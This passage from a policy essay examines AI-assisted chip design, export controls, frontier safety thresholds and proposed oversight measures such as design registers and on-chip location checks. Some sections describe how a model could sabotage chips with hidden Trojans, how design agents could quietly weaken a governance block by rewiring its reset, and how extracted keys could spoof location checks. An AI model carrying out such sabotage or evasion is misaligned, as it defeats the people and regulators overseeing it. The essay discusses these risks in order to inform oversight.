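In August 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of some EDA software for gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, which reduces leakage at very small sizes. Samsung introduced them at 3 nanometres and TSMC at 2. The rule covers software specially designed to turn RTL into a layout for such transistors, or to optimise their power or timing, but not ordinary tools for older processes.

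In late May 2025, the department went much further and told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell EDA software to China. It withdrew the demand about five weeks later, in early July, after a trade agreement between the two countries, but the 2022 rule stayed in place. Even so, the episode gave Chinese companies a reason to avoid relying on American tools. In June, the Chinese EDA company Empyrean said it planned to take advantage of the restrictions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Empyrean Technology*.

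US export rules generally don't apply to software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, with exceptions such as some encryption software, so people in China can download Yosys, OpenROAD and SKY130 without a licence. The exemption covers the published files but not everything people do with them. A chip designed with free tools can still be subject to export controls, and an American engineer may still need a licence to help certain Chinese companies.

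RISC-V, a public instruction set standard, is the most disputed case. The organisation that maintains it moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about political disruption. In 2023, several members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to restrict American cooperation with China on RISC-V, arguing that China was using it to escape dependence on Western processor technology. Opponents replied that China already had the standard, so a restriction would mainly keep American engineers from helping to shape it.

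Opponents of export controls have the stronger argument about the standard itself, because most of the difficulty in making a fast processor lies in the circuits that carry out the instructions. The case for controls is stronger for private technical help with an advanced core, which China can't download.

### Two new rules from 2026

In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad, but not using them through a website or programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public.

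Chip companies often want to run an agent on their own computers because their process design kits (PDKs) are confidential. If the final list includes chip design agents, a Chinese supplier might need a licence to install one on a foreign customer's computers but not to offer the same agent online, where such a customer would be less able to use it.

A US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts remote access to computing power. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule could slow the training of Chinese models that write RTL or operate EDA tools, but it should have less effect on simulation and layout, which mostly run on ordinary processors.

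The rule may also affect designers outside China. Kimi K3, the better of the two local models in Yoshioka's test, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A university that can't send its PDK to the cloud would then wait longer for a better local model, unless another developer released one.

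### Can AI and open tools defeat the controls?

Some people expect AI and open tools to make chip controls ineffective, because a small team anywhere could design its own accelerator. They are right that these tools reduce design labour. Agents can already build small processors and adapt existing circuits, and nobody can take back published RTL.

However, open processes are far too old for a competitive AI chip. Intel's Pentium 4 from 2002, made on a 130-nanometre process, had 55 million transistors on 146 square millimetres. At that density, AMD's MI455X, with its 320 billion transistors, would need about 850,000 square millimetres of silicon, or 12 of the largest standard wafers. It would also run more slowly and use far more power, and better RTL can't make up a difference of that size.

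The more realistic case is a large Chinese company with access to SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, which makes chips of roughly the 7-nanometre class without the most advanced lithography machines. If AI made the company's accelerator 5% smaller, which is near the middle of the estimates for OpenAI's Jalapeño, each wafer would hold about 5% more chips. By comparison, TSMC more than doubled the density of its logic between its 7- and 3-nanometre processes. AI-designed circuits would therefore make up for only a small part of what the company loses by not having a newer factory.

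Controls can also work at the factory, which can refuse to make a chip whether a person or an AI agent designed it. A US rule from January 2025 required factories to presume that chips made at 16 nanometres or below are restricted AI chips unless approved companies confirm otherwise.

Controls on EDA software are more vulnerable because AI agents are good at writing software and could help Chinese companies replace restricted tools sooner. But a new tool also needs accurate data from a factory, and a tool for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors has little commercial use without a factory that can make them. AI is therefore likely to weaken controls on design software within a few years, but much less likely to defeat controls on lithography machines, memory and finished chips.

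### Chinese design agents and the manufacturing bottleneck

Chinese companies are working on both tools and agents. TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026) reports that Huawei has linked software from several Chinese suppliers and used it on an actual chip. The head of Phlexing, one of those suppliers, called this the industry's first successful integration of a Chinese tool chain. The article doesn't give the chip's manufacturing process or compare the results with those from American tools. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) describes how Empyrean is buying companies to fill its gaps in verification, place and route, and logic optimisation.

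Empyrean also says that agents cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). Even if the rest of a two-year project had to wait for that task, saving three weeks would shorten the project by only about 3%.

NovaSilicon, a startup founded in May 2026, wants its agents to carry out entire chip orders. 新智元's *中国AI突破「造芯方法论」！Agent军团接管芯片设计全流程* (2026), a very enthusiastic report, puts its funding at nearly 100 million yuan and mentions a large order from a leading customer. The report doesn't name a finished chip, so, as with the American startups, there is evidence of interest but not yet of a working product.

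Chinese planners seem to recognise that design is only part of the problem. *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging* (Li, 2026) reports that the city's plan also covers manufacturing, testing, equipment and materials. Huawei hopes to get around its lack of advanced lithography by stacking circuits in three dimensions. *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) reports that the company aims for the equivalent of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, and that Empyrean has released a checking tool for stacked chips. Analysts told Cao that Chinese EDA companies still face a difficult task.

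Stacking is the most plausible way for better design to make up for older factories, because it requires new design tools rather than smaller transistors. But two stacked layers need roughly twice as much processed silicon as one, a fault in either can ruin both, and heat escapes less easily from the middle. If Huawei is short of wafers, stacking could improve each chip but reduce the number Huawei can make.

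### Benefits and risks of openness

Education benefits most clearly. Most of the customers Tiny Tapeout lists publicly are universities, and the IEEE's *SSCS “PICO” Open-Source Chipathon*, a chip design contest, accepts participants from any country. Students can test a chip they designed, which used to require a well-funded laboratory. Yoshioka worries that agents could take away some of this experience. Engineers who never draw a layout or measure a failed chip may not learn to notice the faults that automatic checks miss.

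Open tools also help competition, mainly in small markets. A maker of medical or scientific instruments might never sell enough devices to pay for commercial EDA licences, but could afford a $7,000 production run. Open tools do little for competition in data-centre accelerators, where licences are a small part of the cost.

Open designs are also easier to inspect. Outsiders can read the design, repeat its synthesis and compare the result with the published layout to look for mistakes and hidden changes. But they can't tell from the files whether a factory made exactly that layout. Attackers can study the same files, and they can add harmful code to the public collections that models learn from.

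A military under sanctions could also use open tools and agents to design chips, and many weapons need nothing newer than a 130-nanometre process. But it would still need a factory willing to make the chips, and countries with their own old factories generally already have engineers and copies of commercial software, so the extra risk from open tools is probably small for now. Restricting the tools would have little effect on people who already have the files, but it would cut students and small companies off from the updates and shared production runs they depend on.

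## Overseeing AI that helps design its own computing hardware

OpenAI and Google already use AI to help design the chips it runs on. Faster hardware progress would give governments and safety researchers less time to respond to more capable AI. The estimates above suggest that AI's effect on hardware progress is small so far and that a better design takes a year or two to reach data centres, but both could change.

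The gains may also go mainly to companies that have both leading models and their own chips. A company that only develops models has to wait for its supplier's next chip, while chipmakers without models of their own have to pay for access to the best ones. Google and OpenAI have both, and OpenAI has no plans to sell its Jalapeño chip.

Responsibility for a design can also become unclear. Suppose an accelerator multiplies two particular numbers incorrectly and ruins a training run. A model from one company wrote the circuit and its tests, another company's software produced the layout, and an engineer approved the result along with hundreds of other changes. The two companies and the engineer could each blame the others. A simple rule would hold the company that orders the tape-out responsible, whatever tools it used. That company could still recover money from its suppliers, but only if it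 had kept records of which agent changed what.

### What the companies intend

When OpenAI announced Jalapeño, it described a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure makes computing more efficient, which leads to more capable models and better products, and the revenue pays for the next generation of infrastructure. It added that the models it sells are helping to improve the hardware for future models. OpenAI's finance chief calls this the company's "compounding advantage" in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026).

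These statements show that OpenAI wants such a cycle, but they don't measure how much each step speeds up the next. Most of the cycle also depends on revenue, so any successful technology company could describe its business this way, even if people designed all its chips.

Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, has had a similar aim for years. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* describes his plan at Google for a "mutually-reinforcing loop of hardware and algorithmic design". In August 2026 he left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research by having AI propose experiments, run them, study the results and try again. The company plans to start with machine learning research, use the results to optimise its own technology, and later move to fields such as medicine and solar energy. It doesn't list chip design among its targets, but the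 founders mention TPUs and AlphaChip among their past work.

On 2 December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people. He wrote that it had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and was at least ten times as productive per person as what the team had seen elsewhere. He didn't say which metrics he used or what counts as a loop. One loop could be a short run that changed a single setting, so the total is weak evidence of how fast the company's AI is improving.

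*Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Should Automate Chip Design First*, by the forecaster FutureSearch, gives Dean's company a 21% chance of a recognised breakthrough in chip design by the end of 2028 if it makes that its main applied field, the highest figure among six fields. FutureSearch also found no safety or policy jobs among the company's first openings, and its median forecast for a formal safety framework is January 2031. The framework may come sooner, since the company has grown faster than FutureSearch expected. FutureSearch thought it would need until June 2027 to hire 20 people besides the founders, but it had 39 by December 2026.

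### Whether current rules cover chip design

Several AI companies have published thresholds at which they promise extra precautions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so a gap in the companies' definitions can also end up in law.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) all have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. None of these texts mentions chip design, so whether they cover AI that helps design chips depends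 on how someone interprets a few words.

| Text | Operative words | When chip design would count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, highest self-improvement level | "fully automated AI R&D" | if designing AI chips is AI research |
| Anthropic | "the automation of research and/or engineering" | if this includes chip engineering |
| Google DeepMind | "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" | if TPU designers are such a team |
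| EU code, loss of control | "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" | if a better chip improves an AI system |
| SB 53 | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | if a model sabotages a chip to escape control |

Anthropic's policy is the most detailed and best illustrates the difficulty. One way to meet its threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the expected rate, with automation as a plausible major cause "as opposed to other factors" such as more computing power. If AI designs a better chip, automated engineering leads to more computing power. The policy doesn't specify whether to attribute the resulting progress to automation or to computing power.

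Hardware alone is unlikely to meet the threshold anyway. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Twice the rate of progress would mean 9² = 81 times. Suppose AI doubled the pace of hardware progress, which now multiplies performance per dollar by 1.49 a year. If spending kept growing as before, computing power would grow 3 × 1.49 = 4.5 times a year, and the combined gain would be 13.4 times. The increase in the rate of progress is:

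ln 13.4 / ln 9 = 1.18

A doubling of hardware progress would thus make overall progress 18% faster, far less than the 100% that Anthropic's threshold requires.

OpenAI's tests leave out chip design too. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists five tests of self-improvement. In the one closest to hardware, the model writes kernels for OpenAI's own chips. The others involve debugging research experiments, training small language models, improving existing models and solving machine learning competition problems. Astra solved 78% of the debugging tasks, which was below OpenAI's indicative level for "High" capability. A future model could become much better at RTL or timing closure without these scores showing it.

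The rules cover sabotage better than they cover faster chip development. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both SB 53 and the EU code. The second of the framework's three levels for loss of control includes a model that can insert "hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review", which fits a hardware Trojan. But the framework covers only some risks from models used inside the company, where much chip design takes place. Its definition of severe harm also includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which doesn't describe the effect of getting a better chip six months early.

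### What happens when a company meets its threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research. In its amended prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because the announcement concerned where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

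Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists measures the company plans to take, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

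The wording of such thresholds also changes. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that "doubling the rate of progress" refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, because readers had understood it both ways. A threshold for hardware would be similarly ambiguous, since design time, engineering hours and chip performance can improve at different rates.

### Bills to ban superintelligence or self-improvement

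In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter approach, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to their summary, it would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Companies that broke the law could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

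The summary mentions neither chip design nor self-improvement. The first definition requires a broad range of abilities, so it would exclude an agent that could only design chips. But current design agents run on general models, so a ban or pause on those models would also stop the agents from improving. The proposed agency would monitor leading systems at every stage and could test them on chip design.

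Support for the bill was unclear when Sanders announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). It hasn't become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

A narrower ban would still have to define which uses of AI it covers. A ban on only AI that trains or improves models would still allow AI to help design the hardware it runs on, while a ban on all AI that helps design AI hardware would outlaw normal work at nearly every large chip company.

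### Where to draw the line

Chip designers have used optimisers since the 1980s and machine learning for years. *A Sketch of How to Move Towards an End-to-End AI-Automated Chip Design*, a talk Dean gave while at Google, describes machine learning that already automated parts of the process. He wanted to reduce the hundreds of person-years that a new chip takes. Lawmakers could try to distinguish this established work from something new in several ways, but each has a weakness.

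A rule that covered language models but exempted older methods would miss AlphaChip, which isn't a language model. A company could also avoid the rule by having a language model write an ordinary optimisation program, as MacroAgent's developers did, and then using only that program.

A rule could apply when an agent works without human approval. Companies could easily avoid it by having an engineer click an approval button, and they would then have little reason to make the review serious.

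A rule could be based on purpose and apply when a model helps design the chips that will run its successors. But the work often passes through several companies. If engineers at Nvidia used Claude to design a GPU and OpenAI trained a model on it, AI as a whole would have advanced, even though no company would have improved its own AI.

A rule could apply **based on effect**, when chips improve or reach tape-out much faster than before. This is closest to the actual concern and treats all techniques alike, but regulators would see the effect only after several chips had been developed.

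A broad definition does little harm in a reporting rule, because a company that uses an old optimiser can say so in one line. A ban needs a much narrower definition, since a mistake could stop useful work or send someone to prison.

### Ways to oversee the work

Governments could require several measures, which differ greatly in cost.

| Measure | What someone has to observe | Who could do it | Main cost |
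|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI's share of the work | the tasks agents did on each block | the chip company | record-keeping |
| Tracking design times | dates of first RTL, RTL freeze and tape-out | chip companies and factories | very little |
| Human approval before tape-out | test results, ignored warnings and open questions | a named engineer | possible delay |
| Independent verification | specification, RTL and tests | an outside laboratory | millions of dollars per chip |
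| Limits at factories | each customer, order and intended use | factories, under government rules | delays for many customers |
| Limits on computing clusters | the number of chips and their power use | inspectors and data-centre operators | lost computing capacity |

A single percentage for AI's share of the design work would be almost meaningless because it depends on what is measured. For Jalapeño, a company could report the 3 to 7% of die area that AI may have saved, the one month in ten suggested by Greg Brockman's remark, or more than half if agents wrote most of the test code. A list of the tasks AI did at each stage, with the share of its proposals that engineers rejected, would be more useful and harder to manipulate.

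Design times, measured from the first RTL to tape-out, are easier to compare. A company would have difficulty falsifying its tape-out date because the factory receives the finished layout, though the date of the first RTL depends on the company's own records. A confidential register could collect both dates from the whole industry. One fast project may only reflect an excellent team, but if design times fell sharply at ten companies in the same two years, better AI tools would be a likely explanation.

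Companies already have engineers sign off on designs before tape-out. The law could also require a named person with the power to refuse approval, and specify what that person must examine. If 300 agents each proposed one change overnight and an engineer spent ten minutes on each, the review would take 50 hours. Since nobody could read everything, the approver should concentrate on the specification, the security rules and any warnings the team chose to ignore.

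If a three-month delay costs an AI chip company $2 billion, the low end of the SemiAnalysis estimate of "billions", then waiting two weeks for a reviewer's approval costs about $300 million. The reviewer could avoid most of this cost by starting at the RTL freeze and working during layout.

Independent verification would give outsiders better evidence than a company's own signature. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that self-improvement was the only risk category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, and argues that developers shouldn't decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold that could limit their business.

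Anthropic has tried outside review of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) using a private version of the report and other confidential data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. A similar arrangement could work for chips, but the chip factory would also have to agree because the design files contain its secrets.

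Repeating all the verification of a leading chip would be too expensive. International Business Strategies estimates that verifying a 2-nanometre design costs $154 million, so repeating a tenth of that work would cost about $15 million. An outside laboratory could spend that on rechecking the circuits that protect memory, encryption keys and model parameters.

Factories are a convenient place to collect information because TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. But a layout doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent drew it, so a factory would have to rely on the customer's declaration. A factory could more easily limit chips by performance or customer than by how much AI was used to design them.

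Limits on computing clusters apply to chips regardless of who or what designed them. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a 2026 bill that would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. The ban on upgrades matters because a company could otherwise replace old chips with faster ones in the same building. Of the six options, this would be the most effective at slowing AI development, but it would also have by far the greatest drawbacks, since it would hold back uses of AI that nobody worries about.

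At present, a register of design dates and AI tasks offers the most information for the least money, and outside checks of a few security-critical circuits are worth their cost. The evidence doesn't yet justify slowing chip design itself, but governments could agree in advance on what would. One example is performance per dollar growing at twice its recent rate for two years, which would mean more than doubling each year.

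### Location and usage checks inside chips

Governments could also require chips to enforce some rules themselves. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location, mainly to catch smuggling.

One method measures how long a message takes. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, so:

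maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres from the server. For signals travelling at the full speed of light, the limit is 1,500 kilometres. The chip can seem farther away than it is if the network is slow, but it can't seem closer. The method assumes that the key is still inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted it could leave a cheap device near the server to answer in the chip's place.

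Usage checks would go further. A chip could stop working unless its owner renews a licence, or work in a large cluster only with permission. It could also keep a signed record of its work so that an inspector could tell whether someone had used thousands of chips for one training run. Such checks would enforce a limit on training regardless of how the chips were designed.

In August 2025, Nvidia objected that built-in "kill switches" and back doors would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. A few days earlier, Chinese officials had questioned the company about suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia later developed optional software that estimates a chip's location, which shows that a weaker check doesn't always need new circuits.

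The objection is serious because a fault in a shutdown circuit could disable every chip with that design at once. It applies more strongly to remote shutdown than to a location check or a record that only the owner and an inspector can read.

An AI model shouldn't design the circuits that limit how people can use it or its successors. A company that owns both models and chips has a commercial reason to make the limits weak. A government agency would have different interests, but foreign customers might not trust its design.

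A sensible arrangement would put the checks in a small, separate block with public RTL, so that buyers, rivals and several governments could inspect it. People outside the chip company could write the block's specification and main security rules. OpenTitan, the open-source security chip, shows that such a block can be public, but its tests missed some bugs, so publishing the design isn't enough. AI could still help look for faults.

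The company's agents would still lay out the rest of the chip. They could weaken the block without changing it, for instance by connecting its reset signal to a circuit that software can control. An outside laboratory would therefore have to check the block's connections in the final layout and examine some finished chips. Even then, the checks would spread slowly, because older chips without them would remain in use.

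### The case against special rules

The main argument against special rules is that they could delay useful chips. OpenAI argues that faster chip design can lower the cost of computing across the industry and give more people access to advanced AI. This is a good argument against a ban or a long approval process, but a register of dates and tasks would cause almost no delay.

A second benefit is that chips like Jalapeño do more work per kilowatt. But Friar expects greater efficiency to increase the use of AI, an effect called the Jevons paradox. If chips became 1.7 times as efficient and use tripled, data centres would consume 3 / 1.7 ≈ 1.76 times as much energy, even though each answer would need less.

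Special rules could also protect the largest companies from competition. Friar writes that OpenAI's chip contributes to a more competitive supply of hardware, and AI tools may help other companies reduce their dependence on Nvidia. A company designing a leading-edge chip can afford a check that costs $15 million, but that cost would end most university projects. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting older manufacturing processes and chips below a certain performance level. The competition argument is weaker when a company keeps its chip for itself, because its rivals then benefit only through lower prices for other chips.

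The year or so between a chip's tape-out and its installation may give governments time to react without acting now. For the next few years, this delay is the best argument against strict limits. But it doesn't apply to AI-written kernels, and it helps only if someone can see what is coming. A report at tape-out would give a regulator about a year to prepare for a much better chip before it enters a data centre.
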